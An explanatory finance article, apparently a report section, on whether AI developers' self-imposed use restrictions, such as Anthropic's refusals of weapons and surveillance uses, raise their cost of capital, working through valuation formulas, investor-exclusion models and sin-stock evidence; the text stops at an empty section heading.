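# Do Self-Imposed Use Restrictions Raise an AI Company's Cost of Capital?

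## Use restrictions and how a company's cost of capital is measured

A use restriction is a company's own rule against selling its product for some lawful use. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI), for example, refuse to sell their models for weapons, surveillance or pornography even where the law allows it. The cost of capital is the yearly return a company must offer investors, across shares and debt together, to raise money from them. AI developers need a lot of capital, especially for chips and data centres, so a restriction that raised its cost would put them at a disadvantage to rivals without one. Testing for this effect is partly a measurement problem, because nobody can directly observe the return investors require from a share.

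### What counts as a use restriction

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, publishes a long list of prohibited uses in its *Usage Policy*. Customers may not use Claude to design or test weapons, track people without their consent, or generate sexually explicit material. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but withdrew the promise in 2025.

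Not everything in a usage policy is a use restriction in this sense. Anthropic has a separate heading for illegal activity, such as human trafficking and unlawful drug sales. Refusing that custom costs the company no lawful income, and its competitors must refuse it too. Export controls are the government's decision rather than the company's. When the US government imposed one on Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it, as Fortune (2026) reported. (A control that a government imposed to punish a refusal would be a different matter, since the refusal would then be its cause.)

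Companies also set themselves rules that hold a model back from customers until its safeguards are ready. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, tied security and deployment measures to "capability thresholds", levels of ability in fields such as biological weapons or autonomous AI research. These release rules differ from use restrictions, which prohibit one use of a model that is on sale for others. The distinction is not always clear. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that present models are too unreliable for them, which leaves room for him to change his mind later.

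The published list is also a poor guide to how much business a company gives up. Anthropic does not exclude whole industries, so its policy as written would let an arms maker use Claude for payroll. It also reserves the right to adapt its restrictions in government contracts. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* allowed selected agencies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but kept the restrictions on weapons design, censorship and domestic surveillance.

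### The cost of capital and the value of a company

A company's cost of capital is the average annual return its shareholders and lenders require, weighted by the market value of its shares and debt. Suppose shares make up 80% of the total and debt 20%. If shareholders require 10% and lenders 5%, the cost of capital before tax is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%.

Shareholders, unlike lenders, do not write their terms into a contract. Their required return is the return they expect on average from the share at its current price. It includes the risk-free rate, which safe government debt pays, and a risk premium, which pays investors for risk they cannot diversify away. It may also include extra return for holding a company they would rather avoid. *The Equity Risk Premium* (2011), from the CFA Institute Research Foundation, describes the premium on shares as usually the most important component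 of a company's overall cost of capital. Investors also use the required return as a discount rate to convert future cash into a value today.

Take a company without debt that will earn its owners a cash flow C next year. The cash flow grows at a rate g every year after that, and shareholders require a return r. Today's value is the sum of an endless series, C/(1 + r) + C(1 + g)/(1 + r)² and so on. As long as r is larger than g, the series adds up to

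value = C / (r − g)

This is the constant-growth formula. With a cash flow of 10, a required return of 10% and growth of 5%, the company is worth 10 / (0.10 − 0.05) = 200. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Case | Cash flow next year | Required return | Growth | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 10 | 10% | 5% | 200 |
| A refusal costs 2% of cash flow | 9.8 | 10% | 5% | 196 |
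| A refusal slows growth | 10 | 10% | 4.9% | 196 |
| Investors require a higher return | 10 | 10.25% | 5% | about 190 |

The cost of capital rises only in the bottom row. But the share price falls in every case with a refusal or a higher required return, and so does the money the company raises per share sold. Suppose the company has 100 shares and wants to raise 20. It must sell 10 new shares at the original price of 2.00, but 10.2 at 1.96 and 10.5 at about 1.90. This effect applies only to new shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, states that the company would receive nothing from the shares that existing holders sell in the offering.

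Lost income and a higher required return both lower a company's share price, but they affect its later decisions differently. If only income falls, a new shareholder who buys at the lower price still expects 10%. The people who owned the company when it made the refusal have borne the whole loss, and any new project that returns more than 10% is still worth doing. If the required return rises, some of those projects are no longer worth doing. For example, a data centre that costs 100 and earns 10.1 a year forever is worth 101 at a required return of 10%, so the company should build it. At 10.25% it is worth about 98.5, and the company should not. A higher cost of capital therefore leads a company to invest less, including in projects unrelated to the use it refused.

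Amodei wrote in his statement that Anthropic gave up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party. That rule restricted customers rather than uses, but like a use restriction, it lowers C or g in the formula, and the lost revenue is not evidence that investors raised r.

The effect is larger when growth is faster. If the company's cash flow grew at 7% instead of 5%, the rise in required return from 10% to 10.25% would reduce its value by about 7.7% rather than 4.8%. The shares of a fast-growing AI company are therefore sensitive to small changes in the return investors require, and equally so to small changes in the growth they expect.

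### Expected losses and risk premiums

The cloud computing analyst David Linthicum said in Fortune's report on the export control, "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk." In everyday speech, "risk" can mean either a chance that something bad will happen, which lowers the cash flow investors expect, or a kind of uncertainty for which they want a higher return.

Suppose a refusal creates a 5% chance that the government will retaliate and permanently cut the company's annual cash flow from 10 to 6. The expected cash flow is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.8, so at a required return of 10% the company is worth 98. The threat lowers the share price, but buyers at 98 still expect to earn 10% on average. They will earn slightly more if the government leaves the company alone and lose heavily if it retaliates. The threat is therefore an expected loss of income rather than an increase in the cost of capital.

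An investor with shares in hundreds of companies barely notices retaliation against one of them, and has little reason to demand a risk premium on top of compensation for the expected loss. The investor does have a reason if the retaliation is likely to come when the rest of the portfolio is also doing badly, for instance if a quarrel over one AI company would drag down the whole technology sector. In that case, the investor's required return, r, rises as well.

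Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, highlighted a warning from the about 94 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus that the company's dispute with the Defense Department could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Those lost sales would reduce cash flow, but they would raise the return investors require only to the extent that they tended to coincide with investors' other losses. The warning provides no basis for estimating how much they would coincide.

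With bonds the separation is routine. A bond's yield is the return it pays if the borrower never defaults, so part of the yield merely makes up for expected defaults. Eskildsen, Ibert and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of the True Greenium*, subtracted that part:

expected return = yield − probability of default × (1 − recovery rate)

The recovery rate is the share of their money that lenders get back after a default. It was about 37% for BB-rated bonds in one dataset. If such a bond yields 7% and has a 1% chance of default each year, its expected return is about 6.4%, after subtracting 0.6 percentage points for expected losses. Shares have no quoted yield to start from, so researchers have to estimate their required return in other ways.

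### Past returns

The most obvious estimate of the return investors require from a share is its average past return, on the reasoning that good and bad surprises cancel out over time.

Gaps between realized and expected returns cancel out very slowly. Elton (1999), in *Expected Return, Realized Return, and Asset Pricing Tests*, pointed out that US shares had earned less than the risk-free rate over periods longer than ten years, which is hardly what their buyers expected. In Research Affiliates' *The Equity Risk Premium*, the gap between ten-year returns on US shares and long-term bonds ranges from +18.9% to −13.4% a year over 222 years. This makes small effects very hard to detect. Suppose the difference in return between two groups of shares varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. After 25 years, the average difference still has a standard error of 2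 points. Distinguishing a true difference of 0.25 points from zero, at the usual two standard errors, would take 6,400 years.

Surprises can also be in the same direction for many years. If the company worth 200 in the earlier example has a cash flow of 10.3, which is 3% above forecast, and investors raise all later forecasts by 3%, it will be worth 216.3 at the end of the year. Its owners will have earned 13.3%, although they required only 10%. If this happened five years in a row, a researcher who used the average past return as the required return would overstate the cost of capital by a third.

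This seems to have happened in research on carbon emissions. Earlier studies found that heavy emitters' shares earned higher returns and interpreted this as a higher cost of capital. *Does the Carbon Premium Reflect Risk or Outperformance?* (Atilgan, Demirtas and colleagues, 2023) found that these companies also kept reporting better profits than investors had expected. Earnings announcements accounted for 20–40% of the yearly difference in returns.

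A change in the required return causes a worse error, because it moves past returns in the opposite direction. If investors raise their required return from 10% to 10.25% during the year, the company ends the year worth 10.5 / 0.0525 = 200, the same as at the start. Its owners have received only the cash flow, a return of 5%. The cost of capital has risen, but a researcher looking at past returns would conclude that it had fallen.

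German government bonds allow an unusually clean comparison because each "green" bond Germany has issued since 2020 has a conventional twin with the same maturity and coupon. *Dissecting Green Returns* (Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2021) followed the ten-year pair from September 2020 to November 2021. At the start, the green bond yielded 1.6 basis points less (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point), so an investor who held both to maturity was certain to earn less on the green one. Over those 14 months, however, the green bond lost only 1.53%, while its twin lost 1.90%. The gap in yields had widened to 6.2 basis points, probably because investors' taste for green bonds had grown. This raised the green bond's price relative to its twin's, but further lowered its relative future return.

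Pastor and colleagues found the same pattern in US shares. Between November 2012 and December 2020, the greenest third beat the least green third by a cumulative 174 percentage points, even though the estimated required return on green shares was lower throughout. The green advantage disappeared once they removed the effect of rising concern about the climate. Actual returns can differ from expected returns even for the whole stock market over half a century. In *The Equity Premium*, Fama and French (2002) put the average premium that US shares earned from 1951 to 2000 at 7.43% a year. They estimated that investors had expected 2.55% based on dividend growth, or 4.32% based on earnings growth. They attributed the difference to a fall in discount rates, which gave shareholders a large unexpected gain.

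### Forecasts and valuation ratios

Another approach is to infer the implied cost of capital from the share price, as the discount rate at which the present value of forecast cash flows equals today's price. Under the constant-growth formula, this rate is r = C / value + g, which for the example is 10 / 200 + 5% = 10%. Researchers use more detailed versions of this formula. The measure is forward-looking and much less noisy than past returns. Eskildsen and colleagues averaged four versions to compare green shares with others, and obtained a 95% confidence interval 17 basis points wide, compared with 511 basis points in an earlier study by Hsu and colleagues.

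The method's weakness is its forecasts, which usually come from stock analysts. If analysts expect growth of 5.5% while investors expect 5%, the implied cost of capital is 10.5%, half a percentage point too high. Leaving out expected losses causes a subtler error. In the retaliation example, the price was 196. An analyst who forecasts the most likely cash flow, 10, will calculate a cost of capital of 10 / 196 + 5%, or about 10.1%. The extra 10 basis points look like a higher required return, but they only reflect the chance of retaliation, which the analyst left out. Pastor and colleagues used statistical forecasts instead, which avoids errors particular to analysts, but these forecasts can also differ from what investors expect.

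Many of these errors average out across a sample of thousands of companies, but not for a single company. The cost of capital is hard to estimate for an AI developer whose profits lie mostly in the future, because the estimate depends almost entirely on a guess about growth. Anthropic also had no public share price before its offering.

Valuation ratios need no long-range forecast. In the example the ratio of price to cash flow is 200 / 10 = 20, and by the formula it always equals 1 / (r − g). A low ratio may therefore mean either a high required return or low growth. The ratio falls to about 19 whether r rises by a quarter of a point or g falls by the same amount. Comparing companies with similar prospects helps, but this is easier for cigarette makers than for AI developers. If refusing a customer only reduces income, price and cash flow fall in proportion and the ratio stays at 196 / 9.8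 = 20, provided the cash flow figure already reflects the refusal. If the calculation uses last year's figure of 10, the ratio drops to 19.6, and the company's cost of capital appears to have risen although only its income has changed.

### Event studies

An event study measures how far a share price moved around an announcement, beyond what the market's move predicts. If a share normally moves one for one with the market and falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, researchers attribute the other 2 percentage points to the news. Using a short window avoids most of the noise in averages over long periods. The method requires a listed share, a clear date and no other important news that day. If investors had already guessed the news, part of the fall happened earlier and the estimate is too small.

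Interpreting the price change is harder. A 2% fall, from 200 to 196 for the example company, could reflect a 2% loss of cash flow, a 5% chance of retaliation, or a rise of about 10 basis points in the required return. The price change alone is not enough to identify the cause, but changes in analysts' forecasts around the same date can help. If analysts also cut their expected cash flows by 2%, lost income is enough to explain the fall. If their forecasts already include the chance of retaliation and do not change, a higher required return is the more likely explanation.

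## How investors' refusal to hold a share changes its required return

Some investors will not own certain companies at any price. A pension fund, for example, may have an exclusion screen, a rule against holding companies in named activities such as tobacco or weapons. Other investors must then own those shares. Since the 1980s, economists have used mathematical models to study what return these other investors will want for doing so.

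### Concentrated risk

In the capital asset pricing model, the standard theory of share prices, every investor holds a slice of the whole market. A share's risk premium then depends only on how much the share moves with the market, and investors earn no extra return for risk specific to one company.

This is no longer true if some investors refuse to hold the share. Suppose a company makes up 1% of the stock market, and investors with half of all wealth won't hold it. The others must put 2% of their money into it on average, and they will do so only at a price low enough to give them a higher return.

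Merton (1987), in *A Simple Model of Capital Market Equilibrium with Incomplete Information*, worked out how much higher. The investors in this model have no moral objections. They simply hold only the shares they know about, although Merton noted that institutional restrictions could lead to the same behaviour. The extra required return on a share is approximately

extra return = δ × s² × x × (1 − q) / q

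Here δ is investors' risk aversion (the return they demand per unit of variance), s² is the part of the variance of the company's return that is unrelated to the market-wide factor, x is the company's share of the total market, and q is the fraction of investors who know about the company. If every investor knows about it, q is 1 and the extra return is zero.

Merton's example was a company worth $200 million in a $2 trillion market, so x is 0.0001. It has 22,500 shareholders out of 45 million investors, so q is 0.0005. With δ = 2 and s² = 0.08, the extra return is a little over 3 percentage points a year. Although the company is tiny compared with the market, Merton showed that what matters is its size relative to its shareholders' wealth, which is large. He warned against using the shareholder register to count investors in very large companies such as IBM, because funds hold those shares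 on behalf of many more people than the register lists.

When investors avoid a whole industry, other shares may be good substitutes for the ones they avoid. Errunza and Losq modelled this in 1985 for countries whose shares foreigners could not buy. Chaieb and Errunza extended the model in *International asset pricing under segmentation and PPP deviations* (2007) and explained how substitution works. Local investors have to hold all of the restricted shares, but they can shed some of the risk by short selling (borrowing and selling) the mix of unrestricted shares that moves most closely with the restricted ones. Outsiders buy that mix as the best available replacement for the shares they cannot own. If the match were perfect, no extra risk would remain. Otherwise the local investors require a premium for the remaining risk, and Chaieb and Errunza found evidence of such a premium in eight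 emerging markets between 1976 and 2003.

### The two-group formula

A simple formula combines both ideas. It divides the market into excluded shares, which make up a fraction w of its value, and open shares, which everyone is willing to hold. Investors who together own a fraction e of all wealth refuse to hold the excluded shares. The formula assumes that all investors have the same risk aversion δ and the same beliefs about risk and return.

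If investors with a fraction e of the wealth refuse to hold shares that make up a fraction w of the market, the remaining investors must hold all of those shares. They therefore put w/(1 − e) of their money into them instead of w, an increase of w × e/(1 − e). For example, if the excluded shares are 27% of the market and investors with a fifth of the wealth refuse them, the remaining investors put 33.75% of their money into them instead of 27%.

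They offset part of this by selling open shares to the excluders. The best they can do is to sell β worth of open shares for each extra dollar of excluded ones, where β is the average percentage move in excluded shares when open shares move by 1%. If ρ is the correlation between the two groups and σ_D² is the variance of the excluded group, a variance of σ_D² × (1 − ρ²) is left that no trade in open shares can remove. The extra return the remaining investors require is δ times this leftover variance times the increase in their holdings:

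extra return = δ × σ_D² × (1 − ρ²) × w × e/(1 − e)

Risk aversion is hard to observe, but the market risk premium reveals it. An investor who holds the whole market requires a premium of δ × σ_m², where σ_m² is the variance of the market, so δ equals the market premium divided by σ_m². Substituting this gives

extra return ≈ market premium × (σ_D²/σ_m²) × w × e/(1 − e) × (1 − ρ²)

The result is approximate because the excluded shares fall in price, which slightly changes w and the variances. With a single excluded company, the result has the same form as Merton's formula, with 1 − e in place of q.

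Berk and van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025), published a formula with the same terms and showed that the effect of the price changes is second-order. For their estimate they left out the ratio of variances, since the two are about equal. Their excluded group was the 27% of an index of US shares that fell outside its "FTSE4Good" version, which selects companies on social and environmental criteria. The correlation with the other shares was 0.93. They took e to be 2%, the fraction of mutual fund money in ESG funds (funds that apply environmental, social and governance criteria), and the market premium to be 6%. The calculation is

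6% × 0.27 × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0045%

or about 0.45 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen report 0.44, presumably because they used an unrounded correlation. For a company with $10 billion of shares, that is about $440,000 a year.

Two inputs make the number small. The correlation is 0.93, so open shares can offset 86% of the variance of the excluded ones, and e is 2%, so the remaining investors need to increase their holdings by only a fiftieth. However, the effect grows faster than e, as the table shows for the same group of shares.

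| Share of wealth that excludes | Extra required return |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.45 basis points |
| 10% | 2.4 basis points |
| 20% | 5.5 basis points |
| 33% | 10.8 basis points |
| 50% | 22 basis points |
| 80% | 88 basis points |

Berk and van Binsbergen also tried defining the excluded group more narrowly, as the 18% of the market that no socially conscious fund held. The correlation fell to 0.8, but the extra return was still only 0.79 basis points. They conclude that socially conscious investors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. The investment industry's highest estimates of their share are around 33%.

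### Companies that everyone is willing to hold

A company that turns down weapons work stays among the open shares, at least for investors who screen out weapons makers. In the two-group model, it avoids the higher required return on excluded shares, but its own required return is exactly what it would be if nobody excluded anything. The excluders spend β × w of their wealth, or β × w × e in total, on more open shares to replace the ones they gave up. The remaining investors sell open shares worth exactly the same amount to offset their extra risk, so the price does not change.

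The most a company can gain from its refusal is then the value it would otherwise have lost to the penalty. For the example company from the previous section, with a required return of 10% and growth of 5%, a penalty of 0.44 basis points would reduce value by 0.09%. The company would therefore give up at most 0.09% of its cash flow to stay off exclusion lists. If investors holding a fifth of all wealth excluded it, the penalty would be 5.5 basis points and it would give up at most about 1.1%.

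*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models polluting companies that clean up if green investors' refusal to hold their shares costs them more than the clean-up would. With inputs the economists considered reasonable, green investors needed more than 20% of the money before any company would reform. At the time, they had at most 10%.

Other models do give favoured companies a discount, because they assume that some investors enjoy owning certain shares, not just that some refuse to own others. Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor set out the best-known version in *Sustainable Investing in Equilibrium* (2021). Each investor treats a favoured share as if it paid a little extra, and the required return falls by the average of these amounts, weighted by wealth. Suppose investors with 10% of wealth would accept 1 percentage point a year less from companies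 that refuse military work, and nobody else cares. The required return on those companies then falls by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 percentage points, or 10 basis points.

That is much more than the exclusion model gives for the same 10% of wealth, but the enthusiasts would have to put an extra 5.6% of their wealth into that one company, given Merton's figures for risk aversion and company-specific variance. A fund with a limit on single holdings could not do this, so the discount would be smaller. The 1 percentage point is also an assumption. Many investors say they care about a company's conduct, but the model assumes they will accept a lower return for it.

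*Responsible Investing* (Pedersen, Fitzgibbons and Pomorski, 2021) includes investors who ignore ESG scores and others who use them only to forecast profits. If most investors ignore the scores, and companies with good scores are more profitable than expected, those companies' shares are underpriced and earn higher returns. A good score lowers a company's required return only when enough investors value the score for its own sake. Zerbib (2022) combined investors' tastes and their exclusion of certain shares in one model, with a separate premium for each.

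The kind of model that applies to a company that refuses some uses of its products depends on how its investors choose shares. A fund that excludes weapons makers and otherwise buys the index lowers the company's required return very little, if at all. Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices*, modelled funds that hold an index without the most polluting companies. The other companies' share prices rose about a tenth as much as the excluded companies' prices fell. A fund that seeks out companies because of what they refuse to do would lower their required return directly.

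### When investors shun the refusing company

An AI developer that refuses to work with the armed forces can also face the penalty, if some investors decline to own it for that reason. For example, a state legislature might forbid its pension fund to hold companies that boycott the defence industry. The two-group formula then applies with the developer in the excluded group, and e is the share of wealth held by investors who avoid it.

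Investors' refusal to hold a share raises its required return only if they stay away regardless of price. Most investors who dislike a use restriction because it costs the company money probably pay less for the shares, which does not raise the return they require.

The investors who stay away must also control a large part of the money available to the company. For a listed company, that is most of the money in the stock market. A private company can sell its shares only to a much smaller group, such as venture capital firms, sovereign wealth funds and large technology companies. In Merton's terms, a private company is large relative to the wealth of its potential owners, so the refusal of a few big investors could have a much larger effect.

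A single company also differs from a broad group in how well investors can replace it. Its share of the market, w, is much smaller than the 27% in Berk and van Binsbergen's calculation, which lowers the extra return. But its variance is usually higher than the market's and its correlation with other shares is lower, which raises it. Merton attributed half of a typical share's variance to the company itself, compared with 14% for Berk and van Binsbergen's excluded group. A later section quantifies these differences for an AI company.

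Some investors may exclude companies that make weapons, while others exclude companies that refuse to. In the taste model, opposite preferences cancel out and leave the required return unchanged if they are equally strong and the two groups of investors are equally wealthy. Exclusions do not cancel out, because each group leaves the shares it avoids to fewer owners. Both kinds of company can therefore have a higher required return, and a company deciding whether to make weapons would compare the two increases.

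### How elastic demand for shares is

All these numbers depend on how readily other investors buy what the excluders sell. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which investors increase their holdings when the price falls by 1%. In Berk and van Binsbergen's baseline, other investors take over 2% of the excluded shares. At the example company's growth rate, an extra 0.44 basis points of required return lowers the price by only 0.09%, so the elasticity is about 23.

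The main objection to the exclusion models is that real demand is far less elastic than they imply. *Macro Finance in Inelastic Markets* (Koijen, 2022) pointed out that in standard models, a sovereign wealth fund could buy 10% of the US stock market and raise prices by less than 1%. Differences in investors' tastes therefore have little effect in these models. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2023) estimated instead that each dollar invested in the stock market raises its total value by $5. *Discussion of In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Vayanos, 2020) traced the low elasticity in Gabaix and Koijen's theory to the restricted mandates of fund managers. For instance, a fund that must keep a fixed proportion of its money in shares cannot buy many more of them just because they are cheap.

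The $5 figure applies to money that enters the stock market as a whole, for instance from bonds. Exclusion usually involves selling one company's shares to buy another's, which has a smaller effect because individual shares are closer substitutes for each other than shares and bonds are. According to Cheng and colleagues, the studies that Gabaix and Koijen surveyed suggest that buying 1% of a company's shares raises its share price by about 1%. Van der Beck (2023) estimated that a dollar flowing into ESG shares raises their value by $0.70.

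Even these smaller effects are much larger than those in the two-group model. If investors with 2% of wealth sell the example company's shares and the price falls by 2% with no change in expected cash flows, its required return rises by about 10 basis points, more than 20 times Berk and van Binsbergen's baseline.

In *Which Investors Matter for Equity Valuations and Expected Returns?* (2024), Koijen, Richmond and Yogo used investors' reported holdings to estimate the demand of different kinds of institution separately. They concluded that climate-related shifts in demand could greatly affect share prices.

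Cheng and colleagues built low elasticity into an exclusion model by adding passive investors, who hold the whole market index and don't buy more of a share when its price falls. Only active investors buy what the excluders sell. The only change to the two-group formula is that e/(1 − e) becomes e/a, where a is active investors' fraction of all wealth. If excluders hold 2% of wealth and passive investors hold 90% of the rest, a is 9.8%, and Berk and van Binsbergen's baseline rises from 0.45 to about 4.5 basis points.

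Cheng and colleagues modeled a market of 500 equal-sized companies in which green funds dropped the five most polluting each year for ten years. The green funds held between 5% and 15% of wealth, and passive investors held between 50% and 90% of the rest. They chose 90% as the upper limit because many nominally active funds follow an index closely or rarely trade. The required return on the most polluting companies rose by 1–2 basis points at the low end of these ranges and by 18–24 at the high end, where their share prices fell by 2.8–6.3%. When they doubled the green funds' share of wealth to 30%, the required return rose by 41–49 basis points.

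Exclusion affected larger companies more, because active investors had to take on more of a single company's risk. When one of the excluded companies was four times as large, its price fell by 7.4–12.6%. The effect was also larger when the excluded companies shared a risk that others had much less of. With large shocks from climate policy, exclusion added 93–136 basis points. But the most polluting companies already had a required return 7–12 percentage points higher than the cleanest ones before any investor excluded them, because they were riskier. A study that attributed the whole gap between the two groups' returns to exclusion would therefore greatly overstate its effect.

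The high estimates depend on investors with 15% of wealth excluding the same companies. Sustainable funds of every kind held about $3.56 trillion at the end of 2024, or 6.8% of the money in funds worldwide, according to Morgan Stanley figures that Cheng and colleagues cite. Funds that follow the net-zero strategy in the model held only $289 billion in early 2023. But even with 90% passive investors, the price effects in the model were somewhat smaller than Van der Beck's estimate, so true demand may be less elastic than in the model.

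Other replies address the objection as a whole. Berk and van Binsbergen looked for price changes when companies entered or left a social index, and detected no effect on the cost of capital. A price fall also affects the required return only while it lasts. If a share drops when funds sell it and recovers within a year, the buyers make a one-time gain, and a company that raises money afterwards pays no more than before. Merton's result may also depend on his model covering a single period. In the version in Shapiro (2002), *The Investor Recognition Hypothesis in a Dynamic General Equilibrium*, investors trade over time, and a little-known share need not have a higher risk premium than a better-known share with lower volatility.

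The evidence for low elasticity seems strong enough that 0.44 basis points is probably too low for the shares Berk and van Binsbergen studied. But for a penalty to exceed about 25 basis points, more investors would have to refuse to hold the shares than do now, or the excluded companies would have to have a large risk in common.

### Companies whose classification is disputed

The models classify each company as either excluded or not, but investors' exclusion rules often differ. A developer that sells AI to an army but forbids using the AI to control weapons might fail one fund's weapons screen and pass another's.

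Qadi, Sharma and Medda (2026), in *The Price of Permission*, studied this using Islamic investment rules, which bar companies with too much debt or income from prohibited activities. Several organizations publish such rules, with different thresholds. In their model, a share's risk premium is inversely proportional to the fraction of all capital whose rules permit holding it. The number of rulebooks a company passes is therefore a poor guide to its premium. Failing one that governs 8% of capital raises the premium by 8.7%, while failing three that together govern 1% raises it by only 1%. The authors assumed that shares are uncorrelated, which exaggerates the effect because it leaves investors no substitutes for an excluded share.

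Their evidence on prices is mixed. In September 2023, a rule change by S&P Dow Jones Indices made 313 more US companies eligible for its Islamic indexes, but they found no reliable change in the companies' share prices. In Malaysia, 410 companies newly added to the official list, which a government regulator publishes, did slightly better than similar companies, but the difference could have been chance. Among the 295 that traded most actively, the gain was 1.76 percentage points over ten trading days. The listing may not explain all of that gain, because one test found that these companies' returns already differed from those of the comparison group in the 20 days before listing. Ownership records did not show which investors had bought the shares.

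## Evidence from alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares

Investors have avoided alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies on moral grounds for longer than any others. Researchers call their shares sin stocks, and some studies also include weapons makers. If exclusion by investors raises the cost of capital anywhere, it should do so in these industries, because many institutions have avoided them for decades.

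In the standard study, *The price of sin* (2009), Hong and Kacperczyk found that US sin stocks returned about 2.5–3.5% a year more than comparable shares. They attributed this to investors avoiding the shares and to the risk of lawsuits. Later researchers mostly agree that the returns were high but disagree about why. In *Measuring Business Social Irresponsibility* (2023), Boustanifar and Schwarz see no consensus on whether exclusion by investors raises these companies' cost of capital.

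### Hong and Kacperczyk's study

The sample has 193 US companies listed at some time between 1926 and 2006: 36 in tobacco, 62 in alcohol and 95 in gambling. It includes any company with a division in one of these industries, so some are conglomerates. The number of companies in the sample at any one time peaked at 116 in 1997 and fell to 56 by 2006. Tobacco companies counted as sin stocks only from 1965, the year after a US government report concluded that smoking causes lung cancer.

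Hong and Kacperczyk compared alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies with restaurants, hotels, leisure companies, and makers of food and soft drinks, which also sell to consumers. Some classification systems put beer with soft drinks and tobacco with food.

From 1980 to 2006, institutions held about 23% of the average sin stock and 28% of comparable shares. The gap was significant only at the 10% level, so chance alone would produce one this large up to a tenth of the time. In data up to 1997, banks, insurers, pension funds and universities held 2.7 percentage points less of sin stocks than of comparable shares. Mutual funds and investment advisers, a group that includes hedge funds, held only 1.1 points less, a gap that could be due to chance. This is the pattern to expect if some institutions avoid the shares on principle and investors who care only about returns buy them instead.

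Hong and Kacperczyk measured returns in two ways. In the time-series test, they followed a portfolio that bought sin stocks and sold the comparable shares short. They then removed the part of its return that came from market movements and from the tendency of small companies, cheap companies and recent winners to outperform. In the cross-sectional test, they compared individual shares month by month, adjusting for each company's size, valuation, past returns and other traits.

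| Test | Extra return per month (basis points) | Standard error | Extra return per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time series, 1965–2006 | 26 | 13 | 3.1% |
| Cross-section, 1965–2006 | 29 | 13 | 3.5% |
| Cross-section without tobacco | 21 | 13 | 2.5% |
| Cross-section without the comparison industries | 15–21 | 14–16 | 1.8–2.5% |
| Europe and Canada, 1985–2006 | 21 | 13 | 2.5% |

The standard errors are large. Within two standard errors, the time-series result is compatible with a premium anywhere from zero to about 6% a year. The result excluding tobacco shares and the result for Europe and Canada are significant only at the 10% level, and the result without a control for the comparison industries is not significant even at that level. The control matters because food, soft drink, leisure and restaurant shares returned about 20 basis points a month less than other shares with similar traits.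 Hong and Kacperczyk argue that it is essential for separating the effect of being a sin stock from that of the wider industry, but it also means that part of the measured premium comes from the comparison group's low returns.

Share prices also suggest that sin stocks have a higher required return. They were about 15% cheaper than comparable companies relative to book value or earnings, and 20% cheaper relative to earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Hong and Kacperczyk used the constant-growth formula to estimate that sin stocks' required return was about 2 percentage points higher, assuming that a typical share has a required return of 12% and growth of 4%. The exact figure for a 17% discount is 1.6 points, because the gap between required return and growth must widen from 8% to 8% / 0.83 = 9.6%.

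This estimate is less vulnerable to lucky returns, but slower expected growth would lower the ratios just as much as a higher cost of capital would. Hong and Kacperczyk adjusted for profitability over the following three years, but not for growth after that. Investors in cigarette makers may well have expected sales to shrink in the long run.

Debt also made up a larger share of sin companies' total market value, 5.2 percentage points above the typical 27%, which fits the idea that selling shares was expensive for them. However, a low share price raises this ratio even if a company borrows nothing extra. The gap was 6.9 points but not statistically significant when the ratio used the book value of shares instead.

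### Whether exclusion could have such a large effect

The exclusion models imply a much smaller premium. According to Hong and Kacperczyk, about 12% of professionally managed US money was subject to some social screen in 2001, and sin stocks were about 5% of the market. Their sin portfolio had 1.6 times the variance of the market. With a market premium of 6%, and the generous assumption that sin stocks are uncorrelated with all other shares, the two-group formula from the previous section gives

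6% × 1.6 × 0.05 × (0.12/0.88) ≈ 0.065%

or 6.5 basis points a year. The premium in the data is around 40 times as large. Even if 90% of the remaining investors were passive, as in the high case modelled by Cheng and colleagues, the formula would give only about 65 basis points.

The ownership data allow a rougher check without the formula. Institutions held 5 percentage points less of sin companies than of other companies. Cheng and colleagues cite an estimate that selling 1% of a company's shares lowers the price by about 1%. At that rate, sin companies' share prices would be about 5% lower. Given Hong and Kacperczyk's figures for return and growth, a 5% lower price corresponds to an extra required return of 0.4 percentage points, about a fifth of their estimate. The true effect may be larger, because the ownership data do not show how many individuals avoid these shares.

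Hong and Kacperczyk defend the size of the effect with a simplified version of the model by Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner. It produces a gap of about 2 percentage points when 10–15% of investors exclude sin stocks. But they assume that sin companies' cash flows are twice as variable as other companies', which gives them more market risk. Their formula would give a gap of 1.2–1.4 points even if no investors excluded sin stocks. Exclusion accounts for the remaining 0.5–0.7 points, and only if the excluding investors are more than three times as tolerant of risk as everyone else. Real sin companies show little sign of the extra market risk. When the market moved by 1%, tobacco shares moved by 0.63% on average, brewers by 0.94% and gambling companies by 1.12%.

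In a model by Petajisto, a 10% change in the supply of a share that other investors must absorb moves its price by 15%. A 15% drop would match the discount on alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares, but the measured gap in institutional ownership is only half of the 10% change in the model.

Exclusion could therefore plausibly explain a premium of several tenths of a percentage point. It could explain a premium of 2.5–3.5% only if demand were much less elastic than most estimates suggest, or if investors avoided these shares far more than the ownership data show.

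### Lawsuits and unexpected good fortune

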